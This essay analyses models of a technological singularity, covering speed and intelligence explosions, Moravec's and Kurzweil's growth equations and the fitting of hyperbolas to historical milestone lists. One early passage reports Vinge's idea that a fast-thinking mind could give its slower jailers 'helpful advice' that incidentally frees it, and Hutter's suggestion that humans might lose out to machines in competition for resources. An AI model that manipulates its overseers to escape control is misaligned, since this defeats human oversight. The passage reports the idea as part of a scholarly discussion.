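That reply relies on a speed explosion, while Good's argument relies on an intelligence explosion. Chalmers can treat the two as independent because he does not count extra speed alone as extra intelligence. A speed explosion could produce millions of years of thinking by minds no better than ours. In an intelligence explosion without a speed explosion, each machine might be 10 per cent more intelligent than its predecessor but still take two years to design the next. After twenty years, intelligence would have risen about 2.6-fold, growing at a constant rate with no date at which it would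 reach a limit.

Vinge calls a mind that merely thinks fast "weakly superhuman". He argues that if your jailers thought a million times more slowly than you, you could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free. But speed may not make up for a lack of ability. Vinge doubts that a dog's mind run at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of dog life. He guesses that a weakly superhuman mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time.

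A speed explosion shortens the time between designs, but designers who become faster without becoming more intelligent might meet a problem they could not solve however long they worked. An intelligence explosion could get them past such a problem, but Good's reasoning puts no limit on how long the next design takes. Chalmers's combined case avoids both gaps by assuming that speed and intelligence always increase together.

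### Several singularities in a row

If each level of intelligence can build the next, the singularity might be the first of a series. Vinge describes such a series, with each step on a "still-shorter time scale", but gives no figures. In Chalmers's combined case, the ratio between successive intervals is constant. Other writers expected barriers between one level and the next.

In a December 1996 message to the Extropians' list, Yudkowsky proposed defining levels by the step between them, which he called a "Perceptual Transcend". After one, everything a mind could previously have understood is obvious in hindsight, and everything it could have invented is simply obvious. The complicated ideas of one generation become the basic elements of thought for the next. A mind one step above ours would grasp all of human knowledge at once, as we take in a picture.

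The definition could apply again at each new level, giving an endless series of steps, but Yudkowsky doubted there would be a second one. He said that he had thought of the idea in about thirty seconds, and that minds that had been through one step would probably find a better way to improve. He gave no intervals between steps. He was replying to another subscriber, who had warned that progress might level off at some universal point.

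The philosopher Max More, a leading Extropian, suspected that there was a barrier just above human intelligence. He was sure that someone would eventually build human-level AI, but doubted that drastically superintelligent machines would follow immediately. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, called this the best objection raised in a discussion of Vinge's ideas, and answered it with a rough model of a program that rewrites itself.

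The program's intelligence depends on its computing power and on its efficiency, meaning how much intelligence it gets from that power. A more intelligent program can make itself more efficient, which makes it more intelligent still. The process keeps going if each gain in intelligence leads to an equal or larger one, but stalls if the gains shrink too fast. Yudkowsky called such a stall a bottleneck. He expected one at the stage when the program can polish its own parts but doesn't yet understand its overall design. After that stage, he thought, its intelligence would rise rapidly past the human level without stopping there.

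Yudkowsky admitted that More had some evidence on his side. All humans have roughly the same intelligence, so the human level might be a bottleneck for every kind of mind. He answered that our brains are wired by a much simpler process, which our genes set up, rather than by us. Our shared level therefore shows where that process gets stuck, and may be a poor guide to a mind that can redesign itself. This argument weakens More's evidence but provides none for the opposite view, since nobody had seen a mind redesign itself. Yudkowsky allowed that an unlucky combination of power and efficiency could hold a machine at the human level for years, but for ten at most. He thought self-improvement might continue forever, reach infinity in a finite time, or die out unimaginably far above us. His later work continued to examine how much each improvement contributes to the next.

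A barrier doesn't necessarily remove the limit date. If the later intervals still shrank as before, a ten-year delay at the human level would postpone the date by only ten years. But if every level had a barrier that took at least a year to cross, a thousand levels would take at least a thousand years, however quickly the machines moved in between. More's objection concerns a single barrier. To rule out a limit date, he would have needed to show that barriers keep recurring and that more advanced minds don't cross them ever more quickly.

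In his science fiction novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, Vinge made superhuman thought impossible except at the edges of the galaxy. Yudkowsky describes this as a device for putting people and far greater minds into the same story. The barrier depends on where a mind is, not on how hard it is to build the next one.

### Two clocks

A subjective year takes less calendar time for a faster mind, so the acceleration in Yudkowsky's passage depends on whose clock we use. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) calls the software minds taking part in a singularity "insiders" and the biological humans watching it "outsiders". Hutter points out that the enormous acceleration appears when we measure progress in physical time, and asks whether insiders could feel an explosion at all if everything around them sped up uniformly.

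On the assumptions of Yudkowsky's passage, they could not. Each doubling takes two years of their own time, as it always has.

| Doublings completed | Calendar time since the start | Time by the machines' clock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2 | 3 years | 4 years |
| 5 | 3 years and 10.5 months | 10 years |
| 10 | 34 hours short of 4 years | 20 years |
| 20 | 2 minutes short of 4 years | 40 years |

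In the designers' subjective time, the interval ratio is 1 and growth is exponential. They never reach the limit date, because an infinite number of their subjective years comes before it. The extra factor of capability that turned exponential growth into dA/dt = A² came only from the designers' rising speed, so measuring in subjective time removes it.

Outsiders live by the calendar, so for them the limit date remains. If the assumptions held, they would see every doubling finish within four years, but they might not recognise this as growth in intelligence. Hutter expects that for a while they could record what the machines were doing and study it in slow motion, falling further behind as they did. Then their recording equipment would become too slow, and they could measure only crude statistical properties. A society that compressed its information as far as possible would look like random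 noise to them. He concludes that outsiders would see thinking speed up, and perhaps intelligence increase up to a point, but would never witness an intelligence singularity. This is close to Vinge's limit on prediction, and Hutter reaches it by asking what a slower mind could observe.

Hutter also expects the process to stop. If the machines turn a fixed amount of matter into ever better computers, the process ends when the matter computes as efficiently as physics allows. If they convert more and more matter into computers of the same kind, outsiders will have to compete with them for resources and probably lose, and the process ends when the accessible matter runs out.

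Both cases require someone to manufacture the computers. Hutter supposes that the insiders will send designs to factories, which will build better computers and better factory machines at an accelerating pace. If the factories do not speed up, the insiders will be the first to notice the lag. If a new chip takes three calendar months to make, designers who have doubled their speed ten times from the human level will experience the wait as 256 years.

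## Moravec, Kurzweil and Vinge on whether a limit is reached, 1998–2003

Vinge's 1993 essay has no equations, but in February 1999 Moravec wrote some in which computer speed became infinite on a fixed date. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and the best-known advocate of "the Singularity", doubted that anything would become infinite. The three discussed the mathematics in letters published as "Singularity Math Trialogue".

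### Knowledge that multiplies

Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, used two quantities. W is "world knowledge", and V is the speed and memory of computers. He assumed that every fixed addition to W multiplies V by the same factor. One discovery might halve the computation needed to sort a list, and another might get twice the computation from the same number of circuit elements. A computer that uses both does four times as much. With the constants left out,

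V = exp(W).

While a constant number of people do all the research, W rises at a steady rate, so dW/dt = 1. Then W = t and V = exp(t), which is an ordinary Moore's law with a constant doubling time.

If computers do all the research, W rises in proportion to their speed, so dW/dt = V = exp(W). Dividing by exp(W) gives exp(−W) dW = dt. Adding up both sides, and counting time so that the constant is zero, gives exp(−W) = −t, and therefore

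V = −1/t.

Time t is negative and runs up to 0, when computer speed V becomes infinite. Each interval between doublings is half the one before, as it was for the computer designers. Because the model assumes V = exp(W), where W is knowledge, dV/dt equals V times dW/dt, or V², so the feedback exponent is 2. This assumption also means that every doubling of speed takes the same amount of new knowledge, however fast computers already are.

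Moravec thought it most realistic that people would keep working while computers gradually overtook them. In that case dW/dt = 1 + V, and computer speed is V = 1/(exp(−t) − 1), which also becomes infinite at t = 0. If Moore's law doubles speed every two years, then ten years before the limit date computers contribute about 3 per cent as much research as people, and their speed is about 3 per cent above the old trend. A chart of computer speeds that ended then would look like plain exponential growth. Four years before the limit, computer speed is a third above the old trend, and computers match the human contribution only two years before the limit.

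Moravec called V = exp(W) "surely too optimistic" because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect, and searching a larger stock of knowledge may take more computation. He still got a singularity with weaker assumptions, such as V = exp(√W) and even V = W². The latter would hold if the power of each computer and the number of computers both grew in proportion to knowledge. Growth slowed to an exponential only when he weakened the assumption to V = W.

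### Kurzweil's alternatives

*Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002) includes Kurzweil's account of his exchange with Moravec. Kurzweil had started from V = W. When he showed Moravec his equations, Moravec objected that innovations multiply one another's effects. They eventually agreed that V = exp(W) was too optimistic and V = W too pessimistic.

Knowledge has no natural unit, so part of the disagreement between Kurzweil and Moravec is only about how to measure it. Eliminating knowledge, W, from both sets of equations leaves the part that concerns computers. Kurzweil assumes that a given amount of computation spent on research adds a fixed *amount* to computer speed, V, so dV/dt = V. Moravec assumes that it adds a fixed *percentage*, so dV/dt = V². The two assumptions also imply different explanations of past progress. Under Moravec's equations, people working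 at a steady pace produce Moore's law by themselves. Under Kurzweil's, the same people would raise speed only linearly, so computers must have been driving their own improvement all along.

With V = W and dW/dt = V, growth is exponential and has no limit date. But Kurzweil's data showed the doubling time getting shorter. Kurzweil (2001), in *the Law of Accelerating Returns*, put it at three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and about one year by the time he wrote. He explained the change by adding N, the resources that people devote to computing, which also grow exponentially. The clearest version is in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. With N = exp(ct) and the other constants left out,

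dW/dt = NV = exp(ct) W.

The growth rate of W is exp(ct), which itself grows exponentially. The solution is a double exponential, exp(exp(ct)/c) times a constant. It has no limit date because exp(ct) is finite on every date. (The solution printed in 2001 simplifies to the exponential of a constant times t², whose growth rate rises only in a straight line.)

Kurzweil also fitted a curve to the number of calculations per second that $1,000 would buy:

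10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11).

On this curve the doubling time is 4.1 years in 1900, 1.2 years in 2000 and about four months in 2100. Kurzweil told More that he expected the Singularity around 2045. The doubling time in that year is still about eight months, so the curve does not reach a limit then.

This depends on resources growing with time rather than with knowledge. Sandberg sees no clear reason for that, since knowledge should enrich the economy that pays for computers, and he argues that any such feedback would produce a singularity again. If N is proportional to W, for example, dW/dt = W². In stating his law, Kurzweil describes such a feedback, in which people devote more resources to improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, but his equation leaves it out. By 2002 Kurzweil had noticed that a singularity reappears if resources grow in step with knowledge,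 and he remarked how easily the formulas produce one.

### A logarithm instead of a power

Sandberg's "any" is slightly too strong. If resources rise only with the logarithm of knowledge, there is still no limit date. This is the form Kurzweil came to prefer. In terms of capability, it is

dA/dt = kA log A,

the equation that Ord uses as his example of double exponential growth. (Kurzweil's appendix adds a further term in A, which makes no difference to the conclusion.)

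Kurzweil justified the logarithm by comparing knowledge to a network. Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, had valued a network of n users at n². Kurzweil thought this too high, because the Internet would not become twice as valuable to him if it doubled in size. He put a network's value to each user at log n, which makes the total n log n. This is a plausible estimate of a network's value, but he offers little reason to think that knowledge contributes to research in the same way.

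Kurzweil also rejected a mathematical singularity on physical grounds, because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine when matter and energy appear to be finite. In the Trialogue, which Sandberg quotes, he called powers above 1 "difficult to justify on theoretical grounds". He had already written in 2001 that growth rates would "remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large". Max More distinguished a Singularity that forms a "wall" to prediction from one that is a "surge" of rapid change. Kurzweil took a wall to imply infinite change and described his own analysis as a surge.

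However, the finiteness of the world is no reason to prefer his logarithm to a power before growth reaches its limits. A double exponential also passes any fixed ceiling eventually, as does an ordinary exponential, so we should expect all these curves to end. Sandberg points out that the space a civilisation can reach grows at most with the cube of time, because nothing travels faster than light. Anything that needs resources from that space must eventually grow no faster than a power of time. Kurzweil accepted that there was a ceiling, and expected the limits of matter and energy to become an issue within a couple of centuries.

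### How far the limit date recedes

In 1999 Moravec could not solve the cases between V = W and V = W². He guessed that growth would become "non-computably" fast just before a singularity appeared. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, settled the question by writing the exponent as (n + 1)/n:

dx/dt = x^((n + 1)/n), with x = 1 at t = 0.

Dividing by the power of x and adding up both sides gives n(1 − x^(−1/n)) = t. Rearranged, this is

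x = (n/(n − t))^n,

which becomes infinite at t = n.

An exponent of 2 means n = 1, which gives the curve 1/(1 − t) again, with its limit date at t = 1. An exponent of 1.1 means n = 10, so x = (10/(10 − t))^10 and the limit date is t = 10. This second curve is hard to tell from an exponential at first. At t = 1 it has reached 2.87, compared with 2.72 for exponential growth. At t = 5 it has reached 1,024, compared with 148, and at t = 9 it has reached ten billion, compared with about 8,100.

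The next table converts the limit dates to years by supposing that the first doubling takes two years.

| Exponent | n | Each doubling as a share of the one before | Limit date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 4 years |
| 1.1 | 10 | 93.3% | 30 years |
| 1.01 | 100 | 99.3% | 290 years |
| 1.001 | 1,000 | 99.93% | 2,900 years |

Any exponent above 1 leads to a limit date, so machines would not have to improve their successors dramatically. With an exponent of 1.1, each doubling needs to take only 6.7 per cent less time than the last, although this must hold for every doubling.

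Moravec also tried the equation dx/dt = x(1 + log x), whose solution, exp(exp(t) − 1), is a double exponential with no limit date. Squaring the factor (1 + log x) produces a limit at t = 1, and raising it to the power 1.1 produces one at t = 10. Kurzweil's preferred equation is therefore at the boundary between growth that reaches a limit and growth that doesn't. His network argument would have to establish that the exponent is 1 and not 1.1, far more precision than a rough analogy can provide.

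Whether a curve becomes infinite at a finite time matters less in practice than it seems. Starting from 1, the double exponential reaches a million at t = 2.7, while Moravec's curve with an exponent of 1.1 takes until t = 7.5. The double exponential stays ahead until just before t = 10, when Moravec's curve becomes infinite. By then the double exponential has reached a number with more than 9,500 digits.

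### Vinge's reply and the resistive term

Hanson (1998) explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment in a symposium on Vinge's idea, and 13 did. Vinge answered them, and a two-week discussion followed on the Extropians' list. In his answers, Vinge called the suggestion of infinity probably the greatest weakness of the word "singularity", which he had meant as a limit on prediction. He also said during the symposium that he did not expect anything to become infinite. Five months later, Moravec named his equations after him. In his notes for a later talk, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), Vinge listed books by both Kurzweil and Moravec under "soft takeoff", a transition that takes years.

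Vinge also imagined that the whole idea might fail because the effectiveness of software might rise only with the logarithm of the hardware's power, though he did not claim that this was true. In Moravec's 1999 equations, computers would then add knowledge at the rate log V instead of V, which gives Kurzweil's equation, dV/dt = V log V. Growth would still be double exponential, provided that each addition to knowledge still multiplied computer speed.

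Gregory Benford, a physicist and science-fiction writer, made the shortest objection in the symposium. He wrote that any singularity can be made non-singular by "a simple resistive term", and that there are always such terms. He meant that nothing works perfectly, so glitches and failures of power or support would interrupt the few who raced ahead. Nielsen (1998), in *Singularity*, a message to the Extropians' list, doubted this because a superintelligence might get round the obstacles, and an interruption might be only temporary. Vinge said it would be interesting to see what form the resistance would take.

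Benford gave no equation, and whether he is right depends on how fast the resistance grows. If dA/dt = A² and A starts at 1, the limit date is t = 1. Power failures that stop work for a tenth of the time multiply the right-hand side by 0.9, which moves the limit date to t = 1.11.

A loss in proportion to A, such as the upkeep of existing machines, gives

dA/dt = A² − cA.

If c is 0.5, the limit date is t = 1.39, and if c is 0.9, it is t = 2.56. If c is 1, upkeep consumes the whole gain and A never rises above 1. If c is greater than 1, A shrinks. A loss of this kind can prevent an explosion from starting but cannot stop one that has begun, because A² grows faster than A.

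To remove the limit date, the resistance has to grow at least as fast as the feedback. In

dA/dt = A² − A³/1,000

the two terms are equal at A = 1,000, where growth stops. Here Benford is right that there is no singularity. But A still reaches 500 at t = 1.005, compared with t = 0.998 without any resistance. The infinity has gone, and almost nine doublings have happened nearly on schedule.

Innovation can also raise the ceiling on growth. Sandberg describes a model of cities in which increasing returns drive growth toward a singularity until resources run short, after which the city collapses unless an innovation raises the resource limit. Each innovation allows a new cycle of growth, but a larger city reaches the new limit sooner. To avoid collapse, innovations must arrive at ever shorter intervals, and their dates converge on a limit date of their own.

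## Lists of historical milestones, 2001–2024

Moravec and Kurzweil wrote equations for machine researchers that did not yet exist. Kurzweil looked to the past for evidence that the intervals between great events shrink. He published a chart of such events in 2001. The best-known version, "Countdown to Singularity", appeared in *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) and runs from the origin of life to the World Wide Web.

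The horizontal axis of the chart shows the years since each event, and the vertical axis shows the years from that event to the next. Cells appeared two billion years after the origin of life, and the Web appeared fourteen years after the personal computer. Both axes are logarithmic, with each step multiplying the number of years by ten, and the points lie close to a straight line.

A straight line on two logarithmic axes means that one quantity is proportional to a power of the other. Here the power is about 1, so the interval after each event is roughly proportional to the time between that event and the present. Suppose an event x years ago is followed by an interval of x/2. The next event happened x/2 years ago, and the interval after it is x/4. Each interval is half the one before it, so the interval ratio q is 0.5 and the series converges on the date from which the compiler counts.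 That date does not appear on the chart because a logarithmic axis has no zero.

Kurzweil acknowledged that he had picked the events himself, but said the straight line did not depend on his choice. To show this, he plotted fifteen lists together, including those from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The points formed a thicker band with the same slope. His source notes for the original chart, *Countdown to Singularity*, cite geological papers for the age of life on Earth, but it is impossible to determine from such papers which events belong on the list.

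### Modis's 28 milestones

Two of the fifteen lists came from the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis. He had collected thirteen sets of important events and merged them into 28 "canonical milestones", most of them clusters of events. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024) gives the milestones' dates in years before 2000. The table groups them by tenfold spans of time.

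| Years before 2000 | Milestones | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion or more | Big Bang (15.5 billion); Milky Way and first stars (10 billion) | 2 |
| 1–10 billion | Earth and first life (4 billion); complex cells and sex (2.1 billion); multicellular life (1 billion) | 3 |
| 100 million–1 billion | Cambrian explosion (430 million); first mammals (210 million); flowering plants (130 million) | 3 |
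| 10–100 million | asteroid collision and first primates (55 million); first hominids (28.5 million); first orangutans (16.6 million) | 3 |
| 1–10 million | humans and chimpanzees diverge (5.1 million); stone tools (2.2 million) | 2 |
| 100,000–1 million | *Homo sapiens* (555,000); domestication of fire (325,000); human DNA types diverge (200,000); modern humans (106,000) | 4 |
| 10,000–100,000 | rock art (35,800); agriculture (19,200); first cities and fire-starting techniques (11,000) | 3 |
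| 1,000–10,000 | wheel and writing (4,907); Greek democracy and Buddha (2,437); zero and the fall of Rome (1,440) | 3 |
| 100–1,000 | Renaissance and printing (539); Industrial Revolution (223); modern physics, electricity and cars (100) | 3 |
| 10–100 | structure of DNA, transistor and nuclear energy (50) | 1 |
| under 10 | Internet and human genome (5) | 1 |

Each date is an average for its cluster, which may be why agriculture is dated thousands of years too early. On average, each interval is 0.49 times as long as the one before. The last interval is the 45 years from 1950 to 1995. If the ratio had continued after that, the next milestone would have come in 2017 and the limit date would be about 2038.

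Modis used the milestones to measure complexity. He assumed that a milestone's importance equals the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. If all 28 are equally important, the complexity each one adds is inversely proportional to that time. The measure is therefore equivalent to the rate at which milestones arrive, and it depends entirely on the assumption that the Big Bang, the first orangutans and the Internet are equally important.

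He fitted an exponential and a logistic curve to these values. A logistic curve is S-shaped. It starts out like an exponential, slows after its midpoint and levels off. On the logistic fit, accumulated complexity had reached 50.1 per cent of its final value around 1990, so the rate of change was at its peak and would now decline. The two curves make very different forecasts, though they fit the data about equally well except at the latest point, where the exponential is too high.

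| Milestone | Exponential fit | Logistic fit |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2009 | 2033 |
| 30 | 2015 | 2078 |
| 31 | 2018 | 2146 |
| 32 | 2020 | 2270 |
| 33 | 2021 | 2515 |

Modis's "exponential" has a limit date because he plotted complexity against milestone number rather than date. Each milestone adds 2.1 times as much complexity as the one before, so each interval is 0.47 times as long as the last, and infinitely many milestones would have arrived by the end of 2021 or soon after.

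All five dates that the exponential fit predicted for milestones have passed, and Modis says that none of the milestones appeared. The predictions were clearly wrong, since nobody would claim that five changes as important as agriculture happened between 2009 and 2021. But this does not establish the logistic curve, whose first predicted date is still in the future. A hyperbola with a later limit date would also have predicted fewer than five milestones by now.

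The count also depends on how Modis groups events. For 2033 he suggests a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering, and a human mission to Mars. Someone else might already have counted recent AI as a milestone. The evidence for a slowdown before 2000 has the same weakness, because it comes from a single 45-year interval. Modis groups the Second World War, nuclear energy, the transistor, DNA and Sputnik into one milestone and has no entry for the personal computer. Adding one would split the interval into two shorter ones.

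Modis also argues for a decline by analogy with cream in coffee. The cup is simple to describe when the cream floats on top and when it has mixed in completely, but complicated in between, and he expects the world to follow the same course. However, the analogy applies to closed systems, and he describes the world of the milestones as open.

### Schmidhuber's halving intervals

The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber found a similar pattern using a simpler rule, in which each interval between milestones is about half as long as the one before. He began with computing, where his milestones were Schickard's calculator in 1623, Babbage's programmable design two centuries later, the work of Gödel, Turing and Zuse a century after that, and the Web in 1990, another half century later. The rule implied that the next radical change would come by 2015.

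Schmidhuber's *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* extended the series to all of human history. He took 2040 as the limit date, Ω, and an 80-year lifetime as the unit. The first event comes 512 lifetimes before Ω, the next 256, then 128, and so on. *2006* (Schmidhuber, 2006), a companion essay on the next 25 years of AI, added the steps for 2020 and 2030. The dates below follow from his rule.

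| Lifetimes before 2040 | Date | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 38,900 BCE | modern humans spread from Africa |
| 256 | 18,400 BCE | bow and arrow |
| 128 | 8200 BCE | agriculture and permanent settlements |
| 64 | 3100 BCE | writing and the first high civilisations |
| 32 | 520 BCE | Greek democracy, science and philosophy |
| 16 | 760 | printing in China; spread of Islamic science |
| 8 | 1400 | Mongol Empire, guns, European printing, Reformation |
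| 4 | 1720 | Enlightenment and early steam engines |
| 2 | 1880 | second industrial revolution |
| 1 | 1960 | computers, spacecraft and the structure of DNA |
| 1/2 | 2000 | personal computers and the Web |
| 1/4 | 2020 | many computers exceed the brain's raw computing power |
| 1/8 | 2030 | perhaps machines that keep improving themselves |

Schmidhuber allows each date an error of not much more than 10 per cent, but some events miss by more. The height of the Mongol Empire, in the late thirteenth century, is nearly a fifth further from 2040 than the rule requires, and the start of the Reformation, in 1517, is nearly a fifth closer. With several events in each row and room for error around each date, it would be hard not to find a match.

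He was born in 1963 and wanted to see Ω, and he admitted that this might lead him to notice patterns that suited him. He also suggested a more general explanation. People, societies and their history books may give equal space to successive stretches of the past, each twice as long as the one after it. The period from two to four lifetimes ago would then get as much space as the period from four to eight. Important events would always seem to accelerate toward the present, which might explain why there have always been prophets announcing that the end is near.

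As an illustration, Schmidhuber imagined a historian in 1525. Printing had reached Europe in about 1444, Columbus had found America 48 years later, and the Reformation had followed after another 24. If the intervals kept halving, the milestones would converge on 1540. Schmidhuber pointed out that Kurzweil's fifteen lists do not answer this objection, because their compilers may prefer different events but all look back from nearly the same date.

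### Hyperbolas fitted to milestones

The physicist Alexander Panov compiled a list in Moscow while Modis worked in Geneva, and neither man knew of the other's work. Panov's series has 20 events, from the origin of life to the collapse of the Communist bloc. Panov plotted the number of events per year, calculated as 1 divided by the interval to the next event, whereas Kurzweil plotted the interval itself.

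Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, applied Panov's method to Modis's milestones. He did not assume that the series converges on the present. He looked for the limit date that brought the points closest to a smooth curve, and found

rate = 2.054 / (2029 − t),

where t is the calendar year. R², the share of the variation that a curve accounts for, was 0.999. For Panov's series he found a limit date of 2027 and called the fit practically perfect. In Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, the equation for that series is 1.886 / (2027 − t).

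By Korotayev's formula, great changes occurred about once every thousand years around 29 CE and once a century around 1829. The rate then doubled by 1929, again by 1979 and again by 2004. Kurzweil had said that the rate doubles every decade, which would be exponential growth, but Korotayev points out that the growth on Kurzweil's own chart is hyperbolic. Korotayev expects the pace of change to start falling around 2029 rather than explode as the curve implies.

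The billions of years covered by these lists do little to determine the limit date. Moving that date from 2029 to 2129 changes the time between the invention of writing and the limit by about 2 per cent, far less than the uncertainty in the interval between writing and the next milestone. Only the last few milestones can determine the limit date to within a century, and their dates depend heavily on how the compiler groups events.

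Bellina and colleagues refitted both series and got limit dates of about 2058, give or take 18 years, for Modis's milestones and about 2016, give or take 3, for Panov's. They warn that the limit date depends on where a series ends. But their results differ from Korotayev's partly because they counted Modis's dates back from 2020 instead of 2000, which puts the Internet milestone in 2015. When the dates are counted from 2000, their fit gives 2038.

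They also propose a mechanism for the curve, in which new things arise from combinations of old ones and larger combinations are less likely to work. If a combination of i elements succeeds with probability proportional to αⁱ, where α is between 0 and 1, then M elements produce new ones at a rate proportional to about (1 + α)^M. Each new element multiplies that rate by the same factor, much as each piece of knowledge multiplied computer speed in Moravec's equations. The rate therefore obeys dρ/dt = βρ², with β = ln(1 + α), and reaches infinity at a finite date. This shows that combining ideas could produce such a curve, but it is not independent evidence for the curve, because they chose these probabilities without knowing what drives the milestones and estimated α from the same lists.

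### Discrete steps and Charlemagne's forecast

Bellina and colleagues argue that the singularity appears only when the model treats time as continuous. A discrete version, which moves forward in fixed steps, gives a finite number for every future date. They are right, but the numbers soon become implausible. With steps of one year and their value of β for Modis's list, 0.513, two milestones a year become four the next year, then 12, 92 and about 4,500. A fixed step also sets a minimum duration for each round of growth, and any such minimum rules out a limit date.

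For their forecasts, they let each step last until the next milestone, which gives new milestones in 2045 and 2065. Since 2065 is later than 2058, they conclude that the discrete model passes the singularity safely. But under this procedure each interval is 1 / (1 + β), or 0.66, times the one before. The intervals therefore still add up to a finite time, and the procedure only postpones the singularity to about 2103.

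The paper uses the 1960 population forecast to show how unstable such dates are. It says that Charlemagne, with data up to 800, would have predicted a singularity 300 years ahead, and Napoleon one only 30 years ahead. But in the original forecast, 300 and 30 years were margins of error around 2026, so the example doesn't show that the limit date stays close to the forecaster's own time. The gap between 2016 and 2058 is better evidence that the estimates are unreliable.

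### How equal spacing creates acceleration

*Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006), a blog post about the charts of Kurzweil and Modis, shows how a compiler can produce the accelerating pattern unintentionally. Someone who wants to cover billions of years and still include recent events will naturally use a logarithmic timeline and spread the events evenly along it. Each event's distance from the present is then a fixed multiple of the next event's. The interval between the two is therefore a fixed share of that distance, which produces the straight line on Kurzweil's chart.

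Suppose observers in the years 1000, 1900 and 2026 each choose three events per tenfold span of time before their own year. The events will lie 1,000, 464, 215, 100, 46, 22 and 10 years before each observer.

| Years before the observer | Observer in 1000 | Observer in 1900 | Observer in 2026 | Interval to next event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 BCE | 900 | 1026 | 536 years |
| 464 | 536 | 1436 | 1562 | 249 years |
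| 215 | 785 | 1685 | 1811 | 115 years |
| 100 | 900 | 1800 | 1926 | 54 years |
| 46 | 954 | 1854 | 1980 | 25 years |
| 22 | 978 | 1878 | 2004 | 12 years |
| 10 | 990 | 1890 | 2016 | 5 years |

All three observers find the same acceleration, with an interval ratio of 0.46, and each dates the limit to the year of observation. They could find this even if history had not accelerated. If equally important events had happened every ten years throughout history, these observers would keep about one in 30 of the events from 100 to 1,000 years ago, and about one in 300 of those from 1,000 to 10,000 years ago.

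Modis's milestones are very close to this arrangement. The period from 100 years to 10 billion years before 2000 covers eight tenfold spans and contains 24 milestones, an average of three per span, and each span has two to four. A perfectly even list with three milestones per span would give a constant of 1.87 in Korotayev's equation. Korotayev's constants were 2.054 for Modis's list and 1.886 for Panov's.

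The very high R² is partly a result of how the intervals are measured. An event x years ago cannot be followed by a wait of more than x years, because the next event has to come before the present. Long intervals are therefore possible only in the distant past, and any list with a few events in every tenfold span of time will lie near a straight line on logarithmic axes. Even events scattered at random along a logarithmic timeline, with an average of three in each of nine tenfold spans, give an R² of about 0.97. On ordinary axes, where the few oldest intervals dominate the fit, the blog post's straight line through Modis's data had an R² of only 0.7.

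Compilers also choose events that are close to themselves in ways other than date. All ten of Modis's milestones from 55 million to 35,800 years ago concern primates or people, although every other group of organisms was also evolving.

History may still have accelerated. In an earlier post, the same blogger argued that population growth could explain the increase in breakthroughs over the last two thousand years, since more people make more discoveries. The second post leaves open how much of the pattern comes from population and how much from selection. The lists cannot settle this, because both explanations predict more entries toward the present.

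### "The singularity is always near"

In September 2005, Kevin Drum, a writer for the *Washington Monthly*, noticed that Kurzweil's line stopped about 30 years before the present. He extended it to the previous month and found that major inventions should now be arriving about a week apart. Kurzweil replied by email that extending a line on two logarithmic axes is invalid. The chart was meant only to show past acceleration, and a logarithmic axis of years before the present cannot continue into the future.

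But Drum had extended the line only across years that had already passed, so the lack of weekly inventions is evidence against a straight line that runs up to the present, though not against a limit further ahead. Korotayev's formula puts the limit in 2029, and by that formula great changes in 2005 would have been about twelve years apart.

Kevin Kelly took up Drum's point in *The Singularity Is Always Near*. He argued that the chart would have pointed to "now" at almost any time in history. If drawn in 1800, it would have put the singularity in 1800, and if drawn a thousand years from now, it would still show the singularity as near. Kelly called the singularity a mirage that moves with the observer.

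Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, agreed that an exponential looks the same at every point and that the singularity is not a discrete event. He compared it to the event horizon of a black hole, beyond which it is difficult to see, rather than to a point of infinity. But he argued that smooth growth could still have sudden effects. Only a few thousand scientists took an interest in the early Internet as it grew from 10,000 computers to 20,000 and then 40,000, but it changed the world when it grew from 10 million to 20 million and then 40 million, although the curve had the same shape. He repeated that extending the chart was invalid.

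Kelly's objection applies to exponential growth, which has no special date, and to lists whose compilers favour recent events. He claimed that it applies to every chart with logarithmic axes, but events that come every ten years form a flat line on such a chart, with no singularity. If history followed a hyperbola with a fixed limit in 2029, an unbiased observer in 1800 would have seen the intervals shrink only to about 111 years, and the line on a chart of years before 1800 would have bent. Kelly's prediction about Franklin would come true only if Franklin's own sense of what mattered had led him to list many events from his recent past.

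Kurzweil's reply makes the chart easier to defend but much less useful. If the chart shows only that the pace has increased, it gives no date and cannot be used to distinguish exponential growth from faster growth. The reply also does not address the selection of milestones, which could make past progress appear to accelerate as easily as it could make progress appear to approach a limit.

### Lists that would avoid the bias

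Lists written in different centuries would directly test whether the limit is a product of hindsight. Suppose scholars in 1500, 1700 and 1900 had each listed the great events of history, and each list were fitted separately. The limit should fall at roughly the same date in every list if it is real, but later in later lists if hindsight created it. Schmidhuber's historian of 1525 is imaginary, but Henry Adams is a real, if rough, case. Writing in 1909, he put the limit in 1921, or perhaps in 2025.

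A better list would also need a rule for what counts, chosen before anyone looked at the dates and applied equally to every period. For example, the list might include every new source of power that came to supply a tenth of a society's energy. It would have to leave out the most recent decades until later evidence showed which changes had lasted.

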